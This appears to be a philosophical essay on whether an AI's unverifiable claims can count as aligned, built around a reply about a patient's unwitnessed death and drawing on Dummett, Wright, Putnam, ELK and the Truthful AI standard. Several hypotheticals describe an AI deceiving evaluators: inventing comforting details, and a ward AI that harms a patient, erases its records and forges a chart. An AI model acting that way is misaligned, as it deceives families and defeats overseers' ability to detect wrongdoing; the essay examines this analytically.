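Premise 1 is the approval definition, extended to cover misalignment. Premise 2 rules out lenient evaluators who would approve a comforting answer. Premise 3 describes the case, in which no trace of the patient's last minutes remains.

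The conclusion goes further than "we will never find out whether the reply was aligned", since saying that presupposes that there is something to find out. Dummett challenged a similar presupposition in 2007. According to *The Paradox of Idealisation* (Florio and Murzi 2009), he denied that bivalence covers empirical statements that we could once have known but no longer can. The patient's case fits this description, since a nurse at the bedside could have known. Dummett added that realists can never produce a specific truth that nobody will ever know, because anyone who could identify it would know it. They can only offer a pair of statements and insist that one of them is true. Similarly, a realist about alignment can say that either "she felt no pain" or "she was in pain" would have been the aligned reply, but cannot say which, and has only bivalence as a reason to think that one of them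 was.

The argument may not require anti-realism about pain. Dummett treated realism as a series of separate disputes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this approach, someone could be an anti-realist about arithmetic and a realist about the past. One might therefore hold that the patient's pain, or its absence, was a plain fact and that only the reply's alignment status is unsettled, because approval defines alignment but not pain. This modest version is attractive because it allows that someone's suffering was a fact even if the evidence for it is gone.

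### A comment on costly and nonexistent answers

The closest thing to this view in the alignment literature is a reader's comment on Christiano's 2020 essay. The comment distinguished information that is merely hard to obtain, or "inaccessible-as-in-expensive", from questions with no unique answer. It identified the key issue as another reader's earlier point that an instruction to respond honestly does not determine a single response, because a model must still choose which honest statements to make, how precisely, and with what caveats.

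The comment applies the distinction to Christiano's question about what Alice is thinking. If it is really impossible to tell, then our picture of Alice as someone with one definite answer inside her probably does not match reality well. It would be a mistake to assume that she has a hidden property we cannot reach. An AI should instead work out what would be relevant and helpful to say.

This differs from the argument about the patient because, according to the comment, there is probably no unique answer, whereas an anti-realist who follows Dummett only refuses to assume that there is one. The comment also suggests that the concept may be too crude for what it describes, as "the original diamond" is for a stone after a thief has replaced half its atoms. The patient's case does not have that problem if she was either in agony or deeply unconscious. The comment's remedy is also more permissive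 than premise 2, because a grieving family might well find a comforting falsehood helpful.

### What happens to an output without approval

Read literally, the approval definition settles the reply's status. A careful evaluator would not approve the reply, so it is not aligned. Similarly, if a cheque is valid if and only if the account holder has signed it, an unsigned cheque is invalid. If "misaligned" means "not aligned", anyone may call the reply misaligned, which contradicts the argument's conclusion.

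On Dummett's view, as Ask a Philosopher describes it, a statement about something nonexistent fails to be true and so is false. One could likewise treat approval as the goal of an output, so that any output that isn't approved falls short, whatever the reason.

Anyone who wants the unsettled result must therefore define "misaligned" separately, so that an output is misaligned if and only if the evaluator would disapprove of it. An output can then be neither aligned nor misaligned without contradiction, because "misaligned" no longer means "not aligned". Similarly, a film board may neither recommend a film nor ban it. The patient's reply belongs in this middle category, but its status is then settled, because we know that the evaluator would neither approve nor disapprove. A third category of this kind might be useful in practice, and one could add it to a formal verifier that otherwise returns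 only 0 or 1. A realist could accept it too, so it does not depend on Dummett's views.

*On Being in a Quandary* (Wright 2001) better explains what a truly unsettled status would require. Wright understands indeterminacy as a kind of intellectual bafflement he calls Quandary. He holds that it is right to revise classical logic for any subject that is liable to produce Quandary and is also evidentially constrained, which means roughly that nothing in it can be true unless evidence for it is available. Whether this constraint holds for pain is controversial, but it holds by stipulation for alignment defined by approval, because a claim cannot be aligned unless the evaluator would have warrant to approve it.

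The other condition fails, however. Everyone may be unable to tell whether the patient was in pain, but we can tell that a careful evaluator would withhold approval from an unsupported claim. So the modest version, in which the pain is a plain fact and only the alignment status is unsettled, does not work for her.

To make the alignment status of "She felt no pain" as unsettled as whether she felt pain, a supporter has to make it depend on whether the claim is true. The claim is then aligned if she felt no pain and misaligned if she felt some. The supporter must also agree with Dummett that the claim can be true only if someone could have warrant for it. This ambitious version is coherent, but it has all the difficulties of Dummett's view of the past. Approval matters in it only because truth itself depends on what someone could have warrant to approve.

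### Withholding a verdict

Supporters of the ambitious version may decline to call the reply aligned and decline to call it misaligned, but they may not say that it is neither. Dummett rejected bivalence but, as *Unshadowed Anti-Realism* notes, kept the principle that no proposition is neither true nor false, because asserting such a gap leads to a contradiction. "Unsettled" therefore describes what people are entitled to say about the reply, not a third status besides aligned and misaligned.

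Premise 3 breaks this rule because of the difficulty Gardiner raised. If no claim can be true unless something could warrant it, then to say that nothing could warrant the claim or its denial is to say that neither is true, and so to assert a gap. Wright pointed out in 1981 that intuitionists likewise cannot accept that there might be no way to verify or falsify a mathematical statement.

It might seem safer to say only that nobody will ever in fact know whether she was in pain. But this causes trouble too, for reasons set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability*. Let Kp mean that someone, at some time, knows that p. Anti-realists usually accept the knowability principle, the thesis that every truth could be known. Frederic Fitch published a proof in 1963 from which it follows, even in intuitionistic logic, that for every p

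¬Kp → ¬p

In words, if nobody ever knows that p, then not-p. Let p be "she was in pain".

- If nobody ever knows that she was in pain, then not-p.
- If nobody ever knows that she was not in pain, then not-not-p.
- So if nobody ever knows either way, we have a contradiction.

The intuitionist can still say that not every statement gets decided (¬∀p(Kp ∨ K¬p)). In intuitionistic logic this does not imply that some particular statement goes undecided, so the intuitionist can accept it without being able to give an example. Many philosophers find ¬Kp → ¬p itself unacceptable outside mathematics, because ignorance does not seem enough to make a claim false.

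The argument still works with a weaker third premise, that no one has warrant for the claim or its denial and no one knows a method that would supply it, because the conclusion concerns only what people may say. The weaker premise also separates the patient from ordinary cases of ignorance. Suppose an AI says that a sealed envelope on the desk contains a cheque. Nobody has looked, but anybody could, so the anti-realist can agree that this output is already either aligned or misaligned. No one knows a comparable way to check the claim about the patient.

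Still, most people would make the stronger claim that they know the chance to find out has gone for good. Dummett seems to have allowed this. Florio and Murzi quote him as writing in 2001 that the possibility of indirect evidence may be so remote that "we are sometimes entitled to say" that it will never be known whether p. An anti-realist who accepts this must restrict the knowability principle or find some other way to block the contradiction.

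### The claim and the act of asserting it

So far the evaluator has been judging a claim, but the family receives an assertion, and the two can differ in status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dummett's attempt to explain where we get a concept of truth that is distinct from correct assertion. "It will rain tomorrow" and "it is correctly assertible that it will rain tomorrow" are correct to assert in the same circumstances. But they give different predictions when placed after "if" in a sentence such as "If it will rain tomorrow, the organisers will call off the match", because today's best evidence may not settle whether it will rain.

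The patient's case is similar. "If she was in pain, someone should have been with her" gives the family a reason to worry. "If it is correct to assert that she was in pain, someone should have been with her" gives them none, because everyone agrees that the evidence needed to assert it is missing. In his later work, according to *The Truth about Deflationism* (1995), Wright also regards it as a platitude that a statement may be justified without being true, and true without being justified.

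It can therefore be wrong to assert a claim even when whether it is true remains unsettled. This changes the verdict on what the AI might tell the family.

Another of Wright's platitudes is that to assert something is to present it as true. When the AI says "She felt no pain", it gives the family an assurance it has no grounds to give. The evaluator can disapprove of this without taking any view about the pain, so the reply is definitely misaligned as an assertion.

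"She was in pain" has the same fault. It would hurt the family more, which is another reason not to say it, but it is no less supported than the comforting reply. If the AI's trainers penalised only the distressing invention, they would teach it to prefer comfort without teaching it anything about evidence.

A realist who is sure that all the traces have gone can approve the answer "No one can know whether she was in pain," but an anti-realist who accepts the knowability principle cannot, because that would mean accepting that a particular statement can never be decided. Both can approve a more cautious reply, such as "There is no evidence either way, and I don't know of any way to find out." An evaluator can check this reply by searching the hospital's files and talking to the staff. If a lost chart turned up a year later, the AI would have to change its answer, but it would have done nothing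 wrong by giving the earlier one.

Once the evaluator judges assertions, each of these replies has an alignment status. The claim itself, apart from anyone's asserting it, still has no settled status, but developers seldom need one.

### When the AI has to act

An AI sometimes has to make a decision even when there is no evidence. Suppose the patient's family applies to a fund that compensates the families of patients who died in pain. An AI runs the fund and must decide each case by a fixed date. If it doesn't, the family gets no money.

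The rule against unwarranted assertion does not apply directly to paying, because paying is not an assertion. If the right decision depended only on whether she suffered, the anti-realist could not call either paying or refusing aligned. The definition would then give the AI no guidance where it most needs it.

But an evaluator can judge the decision by the evidence and the stakes. In Christiano's example of the two boxes, the operator approves the choice that the evidence favours, wherever the diamond turns out to be. Here the evidence is estimates of how often patients in general suffer at the end of life. The evaluator can use these to weigh the harm of refusing a family that deserved the money against the cost of paying one that did not. The fund might also have a rule giving families the benefit of the doubt, much as courts use a burden of proof when neither side can prove what happened.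 Under such a rule, paying is aligned. If the considerations balance exactly, the evaluator can approve either decision.

None of this commits anyone to the claim that she suffered. If the AI wrote in its letter to the family, "we are paying you because she was in pain", the evaluator could approve the payment but disapprove of the letter.

This may not entirely satisfy the fund's founders. They wanted to compensate families whose relatives had suffered, but the evaluator's verdict on the payment is the same whether or not this patient suffered. An anti-realist cannot say whether the payment did what the founders wanted.

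### Comforting inventions

The main objection to the unsettled view is that it excuses an AI that makes things up. For example, an AI that families consult about deaths nobody saw might always describe a peaceful end, with details such as "she fell asleep a little after two and did not wake". If no one can call these claims misaligned, the developer seems to have nothing to correct.

Training could easily produce such AI. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) warns that people may find a description convincing even when it has little to do with the facts. It connects this with what Christiano called the instrumental policy, in which a model gives whatever answer will score best in training. If trainers can ask only for plausible and consistent answers where they cannot check, a convincing story scores as well as an accurate one. Someone might later expose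 the story if the facts were merely hidden from the evaluator, but nobody could do so in the patient's case.

The anti-realist can give a good reply by appealing to the norm of warranted assertion. The AI had no grounds for saying when she fell asleep, so it should not have said so, and the evaluator can disapprove of the whole story without knowing what happened. This reply relies on the evaluator being able to tell that the AI has no grounds. The AI might fool an evaluator by also inventing a witness or a chart, but an investigation could expose that, so it is an ordinary problem of oversight.

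The reply does not give the family everything they asked for. If one AI says that she felt no pain and another says that she was in agony, both have broken the norm equally. A realist will add that one of them also told the family something false. *Truth Conditions and Criteria* (1976), a symposium by Roger Scruton and Crispin Wright, describes a realist complaint that reducing truth to assertibility makes it a "speaker-oriented" notion that loses its connection with the facts. The norm of warranted assertion is speaker-oriented because it is a standard for the AI's conduct, whereas the family wanted to know about the patient.

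It is also unclear why an anti-realist should care about the demand for evidence in such a case. A realist can say that we demand evidence because claims backed by it are more likely to be true, but an anti-realist cannot appeal to a truth about the patient that lies beyond all evidence. The anti-realist can say that asserting something implies that one has grounds for it, so the AI misleads the family about whether it has any. That seems right, but it makes the fault a kind of dishonesty, which an evaluator would detect rather than create by disapproving.

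The norm helps least when the AI itself has destroyed the evidence. Suppose an AI in charge of the ward gave the patient the wrong drug, recorded signs of agony, and told the family that she felt no pain. Its records could then have shown that the reply was false and that the AI had no warrant for it, but the AI erases them and every sign of the erasure. A realist will say that the reply was misaligned and remains so. On the ambitious version of the unsettled view, no one is entitled any longer to say that the reply was false. Nor is anyone entitled to say that it lacked warrant, because the evidence of what the AI had recorded is also gone. An evaluator could condemn the erasure while it was happening, but a more thorough erasure would leave less that anyone could condemn afterwards.

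## Approval as verification in principle

On the unsettled view, if an AI erases every record of a patient's agony, nobody is entitled to call its comforting reply false. One remedy is to keep approval as the test but imagine an evaluator who inquires better than anyone actually can. On this middle view, a factual claim is aligned if and only if an evaluator who inquired as well as anyone possibly could would approve it, so approval amounts to verification in principle.

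How much this helps depends on what the ideal inquiry is. Charles Sanders Peirce, Hilary Putnam and Crispin Wright each described one to explain truth, or something close to it. None of them was writing about AI, so applying their accounts to the patient is again a reconstruction.

### Three ideal inquiries

Peirce (1839–1914), the American founder of pragmatism, wrote in "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878) that the true opinion is the one on which all who investigate are fated to agree in the end. He gave the example of people who measure the speed of light by different methods and arrive at the same figure. He thought that if our species died out and another took up the inquiry, it would reach the same opinion.

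Peirce also considered facts that everyone has forgotten, such as the contents of lost books. He answered that we should not assume a meaningful question would remain unsettled if people carried inquiry far enough. A few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. This is a good reason to be slow to call a fact unknowable, but it does not show that every event leaves a trace. Peirce later became more cautious. In a 1908 letter he said that by truth he meant the belief to which inquiry would lead, but that he could not be certain there was any such belief.

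Putnam (1926–2016), an American philosopher, identified truth with idealised rational acceptability in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), partly because of a model-theoretic argument against realism. He held that a true statement is one that it would be rational to accept under ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to frictionless planes, which we can approximate but never attain. He could not identify truth with what it is rational to accept now, because a statement can lose its justification but not its truth. Three thousand years ago it was probably rational to accept that the Earth is flat, but the statement was false then too.

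He later explained that each statement has its own good conditions for judging it, and that he had never imagined a single vantage point from which to answer every question. For "there is a chair in my study", those conditions include being in the study with the lights on and having good eyesight and a clear head. By the mid-1990s he had given up the whole account. He had come to think that "there happen to be no intelligent extraterrestrials" might simply be true, even if nobody could ever verify it.

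Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) needs no ideal conditions at all. A statement is superassertible if some warrant for it is available and would survive any further scrutiny and any amount of new information. In symbols, p is superassertible if and only if

∃s ∀t ≥ s: t warrants p

where s is a state of information that investigators can reach and t ≥ s means that t is s itself or an improvement on it. Suppose a nurse's note gives good grounds for saying that a patient slept until four, and nothing anyone could discover would undermine it. The claim is then superassertible as soon as the note is available, whether or not anyone ever completes the inquiry. Wright did not equate superassertibility with truth for every subject. He thought it might serve as truth for what is funny, and perhaps for morality, where it is hard to see how a truth could escape everyone.

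### A forged chart

These accounts give the same result for the SmartVault. Approval based on the camera footage alone would not survive further inquiry, because testing the stone would expose the fake.

Suppose a patient died in agony, and the AI on her ward erased its records and forged a chart showing deep sedation, leaving no sign of the forgery. Peirce's investigators would then all agree that she felt no pain. In Wright's terms, the chart would warrant the AI's reply that she felt no pain, and nothing discoverable would ever remove that warrant. If alignment means approval by either kind of inquirer, the AI has made its reply aligned by forging the evidence. Wright has a defence, because he need not apply superassertibility to the past. Peirce could only say that some trace may turn up one day.

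Putnam's account leads to the verdict most people would want. An attentive observer at the bedside that night would have been in good conditions to judge whether she was in pain and would have seen the agony, so a forged chart doesn't change the verdict.

The drawback lies in the claim that the observer would have seen agony. Dummett allowed such a counterfactual only if something now gives grounds for it, and the AI has removed the grounds. Putnam could drop this requirement and accept the claim whether or not any grounds remain. But then her agony is already a fact, though no remaining evidence can show it, and the observer's approval only reflects that fact. Defining alignment by this observer's approval gives the right answer because we have placed the observer where the truth was visible.

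Dummett argued that errors nobody could notice do not matter. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, everything yellow turns orange overnight and everything orange turns yellow, while a change in our minds makes each colour look as the other used to. A realist must accept that we would then constantly say false things about colours. Yet these falsehoods would have no consequences, and our colour words would still serve every purpose they serve now. Dummett concluded that truth would have lost its connection with practice. The argument has some force for colours, but it does not carry over to the patient, because her agony mattered to her before anyone hid it.

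In his lectures *Thought and Reality* (2006), Dummett counted a proposition as true exactly when we can establish it now or could have done so earlier. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded justification as collective, and the "we" includes people who are now dead. It therefore includes the patient. If she was in agony, she was in a position to know it, and erasing the records afterwards does not change that. I think this is the best version of the middle view for her case, although it covers only facts that somebody was in a position to know. If she was deeply unconscious, she could not have established that she felt nothing, so the view has to count a nurse who could have come in but did not as having been in a position to know.

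### Narrow elicitation

Alignment researchers have used a similar idealisation to decide which questions an AI has to answer. The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues concentrates on "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the human and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world. This hypothetical person resembles Putnam's well-placed observer. The human who asks the question might never be able to work out the answer.

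In their example of the limit, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers believe in miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that the overseers use the word for. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, that answer would be wrong, even though the overseers would see the same pattern. But Christiano and colleagues would not count an AI's mistake about miasma as a failure of elicitation, because the concept is too poor to support definite answers. They also accept an AI describing events beyond human understanding as chance.

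That reason does not exclude the patient's case, because someone who had understood what was happening on the ward would have known whether she was in agony or unconscious. Christiano and colleagues also list features of a clear case in which an AI knows a better answer than the one it gives. One is that the thing in question has observable effects, which the human roughly understands. Another is that something in the AI's computation correlates reliably with that thing and improves the AI's performance. They do not say knowledge requires these features, but a claim hidden from everyone would lack the second. With no evidence about the patient, nothing in an AI's computation could vary with whether she suffered, so the AI would have no hidden knowledge to elicit.

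Christiano and colleagues think that narrow elicitation may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people alive and well and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the harder questions to their future selves. An appendix uses this idea to evaluate an AI's actions. A person picks a delegate from anyone in the possible futures the AI is considering, such as herself tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight. That delegate picks another, and so on down a long chain. The AI then chooses the action it predicts the last delegate would like most.

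This comes close to Peirce's end of inquiry, but for judgements about what is good, and such an idealised process can go wrong without anyone noticing. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, a person watches a ten-second advertisement for paperclips, designed by a brilliant marketer. Five years later, after seemingly ordinary reflection in which no single step looks wrong, the person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this person with the versions who saw other advertisements, almost none of whom ended up wanting paperclips. But they point out that the majority can be wrong too. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, most versions of a person would end up mad, and the rare sane one would look manipulated. Someone therefore has to judge which conditions are good for thinking before treating the final verdict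 as ideal.

### Reflection without limit

Abram Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, made the most direct case for letting unlimited reflection decide what to trust. "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge. In that setting a "predictor" forecasts what will happen and a "reporter" answers people's questions about what the predictor knows. Demski considered a reporter that answers a question X with

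P_H(X | t)

Here t is the complete record of the predictor's computation, and P_H is the probability distribution a human would reach by perfect inference from human beliefs. In effect, an idealised human studies the predictor for as long as it takes.

Suppose someone offers a different reporter. If unlimited human reflection would favour it, the idealised human already takes its advice into account. If not, people could never rationally trust it, even if it does better, because from their point of view it would merely be getting lucky. Demski concluded that any counterexample would have to be a philosophical borderline case, in which the predictor "knows" something although there is no argument that its belief tracks the truth.

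The argument limits rational trust but not truth, since a reporter that nobody could have reason to trust might still be right every time. Demski admitted that the argument would do little to reassure anyone who doubts human reasoning. He also held that an agent judging another's beliefs can compare them only with its own, which may be mistaken. A reader objected that this explains agreement between the agents but not whether either one's beliefs match reality. For the patient, the idealised human would find nothing relevant in t and would answer with the general rate of pain at the end of life, which is a sensible probability but would be the same whether or not she suffered.

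In the comments, Demski described pragmatism about knowledge as roughly the view that "knowledge is whatever the scientific community eventually agrees on", though he added that he had not read deeply about it. He suggested that a pragmatist would reject on principle any counterexample in which the predictor's knowledge goes beyond human science. This would follow if the community consisted only of humans, but Peirce did not limit it to them. If AI systems can belong to the community, a predictor may simply be ahead of the human members.

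### Gödel's objection to fixed rules

Some versions of the middle view replace the ideal inquirer with a set of rules. They might count a claim as true if it follows from the accepted rules, given the accepted evidence. Demski raised an objection to this from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, directing it at inferentialism, the view that the meaning of a term depends only on how people use it in reasoning. Any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer could list, cannot prove or disprove some statement. Gödel constructed one that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system is consistent, the statement has no proof in it and is therefore true. Its truth then seems to come from something other than the rules. Demski inferred that inferentialists must either stop explaining meaning by truth or deny that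 Gödel's statement is true.

Dummett had answered a similar objection in "The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem" (1963). He pointed out that we recognise the system's unprovable statement as true by giving an argument for it. The argument starts from the consistency of the system, which we accept if we accept the system at all. It is a proof in the ordinary sense, though not one inside the system. Adding the statement as an axiom produces a stronger system with its own unprovable statement, and the same reasoning applies again. Dummett concluded that no list of rules can capture everything we would recognise as a proof about numbers. Our use of arithmetic includes a readiness to extend the rules, so Gödel's theorem does not show that truth goes beyond use. An anti-realist can still say that a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it, as long as "prove" does not mean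 "derive in one particular system".

This seems to me a good answer, and it affects how one should describe the evaluator, because "in principle" has to include methods that the current evaluator does not have. Suppose the evaluator is a fixed computer program with unlimited time and memory that never approves a false statement of arithmetic. A computer could list everything this evaluator approves, but no computer could list all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else. So there is some truth that the evaluator will never approve, however long it runs, though another evaluator might prove it.

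### Whose abilities count?

A narrow reading of "in principle" would count only what one person can do unaided in a lifetime. In "Wang's Paradox" (1975), Dummett examined a similar position, strict finitism, which accepts only proofs that people can actually carry out or take in. But someone who can take in a proof can presumably take in one that is one line longer, and repeating this step makes every finite proof count. Dummett regarded the position as incoherent because it depends on a boundary that it gives no way to draw.

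Mathematicians had to face the question in practice in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved since 1859. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that there was no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

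Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory check a formal proof by hand, but there are usually too many steps. Reading Alpöge's proof once would take about 97 years at one line a minute for eight hours every day.

Instead, people checked whether the Lean verification could be trusted. A few days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had explained why AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. One reason is that Lean recently had a bug that could let a false proof through. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, the proof met four criteria.

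1. The formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these come with their own formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

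On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, which a person could read in roughly 160 working days at the same pace. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checking both versions. A computer took five hours to run the final comparison for the shorter version, which six checkers accepted. But a person who read all the Lean would not necessarily follow every inference, because one line can instruct the computer to fill in many steps. Understanding the argument is further off still, since in late November Rubinstein's 265-page guide to it still depended on thirteen hypotheses that the guide did not prove.

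Is this verification by us? Philosophers had a similar dispute about the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the whole proof, so our confidence in it rested partly on an experiment with a machine. Likewise, people know that the Riemann proof is valid because of what several computers did, not because they have followed it.

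I think a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis should still count as verification. Dummett distinguished the most direct way of verifying a statement from indirect ways, which show that the direct way would have succeeded if we had used it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Agreement among independent checkers is very strong indirect evidence. The checkers are small compared with the proof, and people can study how they work. Humans also judged whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, which no checker could do for them. Refusing to count the result would also cast doubt on much of established science, since scientists rely on instruments that no one person fully understands.

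If an evaluator may use tools, what a human can verify in principle depends partly on which tools are possible. An AI's statement that the Riemann hypothesis is true would fail the approval test if the evaluator were an unaided mathematician, but pass if the mathematician had a checker. An evaluator can wait for better tools to settle a question about numbers. Dummett noted in 2004 that a means of deciding a mathematical statement, if there is one, is always available, whereas the opportunity to decide an empirical one may disappear. Even a powerful checker could not settle the patient's case, because it would have no evidence to examine.

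### Undecidable in general

In the June 2026 paper on unverifiable alignment, Gumbau Mezquita proves, much as Melo and colleagues had, that no single algorithm can decide, for every sufficiently expressive AI, whether it is safe. These results leave open whether someone could verify a particular AI by a method suited to it, so they don't establish that alignment is unverifiable even in principle.

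Gumbau Mezquita states that a safety property of one fixed, finite system is decidable, since a verifier could search all the possibilities. The search may be far too long to finish. Chess, one of his examples, has about 10^44 positions, and no machine will ever go through them all. Only the claim about all possible finite configurations is undecidable. He also proves that no general algorithm can tell in advance whether a self-rewriting AI system's next rewrite will preserve safety. Having a second AI supervise the first does not provide such an algorithm, because a supervisor capable enough for the job raises the same problem. An evaluator could still prove that one particular rewrite of one particular system is safe.

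Undecidability does limit what any one proof system can show about individual programs. If a reliable proof system could settle the safety of every program, a computer could determine whether any given program is safe by listing the system's proofs until it found the relevant one. No such general method can exist, so each reliable system leaves the safety of some program unsettled. For example, a program might search through every proof in a given system and delete a hospital's files if it finds a contradiction. The program is safe if and only if the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger system can, so the program's safety can be proved, but not by an evaluator who reasons only within the first system.

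Gumbau Mezquita adopts the convention that a single violation on any input makes a system unsafe. If each test ends with a clear result, one failed test refutes the claim that a program is "safe on every input", but establishing the claim takes a proof, because there is always another input to test. The Riemann hypothesis has the same form. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that it is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n above 5040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ n log log n, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. A single exception would refute the hypothesis, but computers could test numbers forever without establishing it.

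It follows that nobody could identify a claim of this form as a truth no one could verify. If no possible test would refute "safe on every input", then the program is safe on every input, so showing that the claim is beyond refutation would prove it. The asymmetry depends on each test ending. "This AI eventually answers every question" is harder to refute, because an hour's silence does not show that the AI will never reply.

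The claim that the patient felt no pain does not have this form. She may have been in pain even if no possible test could now reveal it.

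## Putting truth conditions in place of approval

If the patient may have been in pain that no possible test could reveal, perhaps we should judge the AI's reply by whether she was in pain, not by anyone's verdict. On the realist definition, an assertion meets the standard for alignment only if it is true, whether or not anyone could check it. Even though the evidence is lost, "She felt no pain" meets this condition if she was deeply unconscious and fails it if she was in agony.

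Let o be an output, e all the evidence that any inquirer could gather, and w the complete state of the world, including its past. Under an approval definition, the verdict on o is V(o, e), which depends on the world only through the evidence, while under the realist definition it is T(o, w). Suppose two histories, w₁ and w₂, differ in whether the patient suffered but leave the same evidence. Then V(o, e) is the same for both, but T(o, w₁) and T(o, w₂) differ. For a claim that anyone can look up, e contains whatever settles it, so a careful evaluator reaches the same verdict as T.

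### Why evaluators would want more than approval

An AI can win approval by deception. The AI that forged a chart showing deep sedation would satisfy every later investigator. Requiring an evaluator whom nobody has deceived would exclude such cases, but this requirement relies on the concept of truth that approval was supposed to replace, because to deceive people is to lead them to believe something false. A defender of approval could instead say that an evaluator is deceived only if further inquiry would change the verdict, but by that definition a perfect forgery deceives nobody.

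Evaluators also care more about the facts than about their own approval. Suppose the patient's family could take a drug that made them content with any answer. The AI would be certain to get their approval, but few families would take the drug to find out how she died. They approve the reply because they believe it. If they learnt that it was false, they would say they had been wrong to approve it, which would make no sense if their approval were enough to make the reply right.

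Christiano made a related argument in his 2020 essay on inaccessible information. If people cared only about something they could check, such as how long they live, they could ask an AI which actions would achieve it and carry them out. But they also care whether someone is happy, not just whether she says so. They care about events far away in space or time, and they want to reach correct moral conclusions rather than merely believe they have. He also imagined a company that made every decision by running experiments on easily measured metrics. It would run down everything it did not measure, including the quality of its code and the goodwill of its customers.

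This supports truth over appearance for facts that are hidden from a particular evaluator. Facts hidden from everyone need a further argument, because caring about a question does not guarantee that it has an answer. Readers can care about questions that a novel leaves open, and an anti-realist who shares Dummett's comparison of reality to a novel may suspect that the family's question has no answer either. That is hard to believe about a real person's pain, but this does not refute it, and the realist must still meet Dummett's challenge to explain how speakers could show that they grasp such truths. The family's concern does show that, if there is a fact about her pain, they want the reply to get that fact right.

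A standard can be useful even if nobody can apply it to a particular case. Courts convict on the evidence, but a conviction is wrongful if the defendant is innocent, even if nobody ever finds out. We need that definition to explain what went wrong in such a case, and rules of evidence to make wrongful convictions rare.

### The truthfulness standard of 2021

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, worked out in detail how to hold AI systems to the truth. They call a system truthful if, for every statement S,

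states(S) ⇒ is_true(S)

In words, if the system states S, then S is true. The formula does not refer to what the system believes. A system that never says anything satisfies it, so they also want developers to make systems informative.

*Truthful AI* uses "true" in a minimal sense, in which "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for other statements. A semantic anti-realist can accept this and still deny that a statement could be true if nobody could ever recognize that it was. The realist definition goes further than *Truthful AI* because it allows S to be true even if nobody could ever establish it.

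Evans and colleagues also did not propose to penalise every falsehood. People often do not know which statements are false, so an enforceable standard has to cover statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, called suspected falsehoods. A suspected falsehood breaks the standard only if it is negligent, meaning that an AI system could feasibly have recognised that it was unacceptably likely to be false. Negligence depends on what information the system had, how well AI of its time could understand the topic, and how much evidence people expect on such a subject, not on the system's reasons for making the statement.

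In one of their examples, an AI that sells hats says the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB. If almost all comparable systems would have given a more accurate answer or said "I don't know", the statement was negligent. Evaluators compare the AI with other systems because judging it by its own abilities would encourage companies to deploy weak systems. But evaluators may use anything they know, including facts discovered later, to decide whether the statement was likely to be false.

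By this standard, an unqualified "She felt no pain" is a negligent suspected falsehood, because some patients suffer at the end of life and a competent AI could have recognised that it had no evidence about this one. The reply would still count as negligent if she was in fact unconscious and it was true. A false statement is not negligent if all the available information supported it. In practice the standard is close to the norm of warranted assertion, which an anti-realist can also accept. The standard is meant to promote truth, but evaluators have to enforce it with the evidence they have, so a perfect forgery would fool them too.

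Evans and colleagues suggest that when evaluators cannot settle a question, they should penalise overconfident statements and allow cautious ones. Giving a probability is not always cautious. Suppose a system says that it has weighed all the evidence and that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. Evaluators could call this negligent whether they thought the figure was too high or too low, because it discourages listeners from looking elsewhere. Similarly, an AI that gave the patient's family a figure would have to explain that the figure was only a rate for patients in general.

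A different problem arises when an AI understands a topic better than its evaluators do. Penalising claims they cannot verify deprives users of the AI's knowledge, but accepting those claims lets it lie freely. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators might check how developers trained the system, or use trusted AI systems to judge untrusted ones. Neither method would supply the missing evidence about the patient.

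Since 2021, researchers have turned part of this standard into scoring rules. SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024, grades short factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates errors from admissions of ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that most tests reward guessing because they give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. They proposed announcing a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A system with probability p of being right can then expect a score of

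p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

for answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. But these rules require an answer key, so testers can use only questions that somebody has already answered. Nobody could include the question about the patient.

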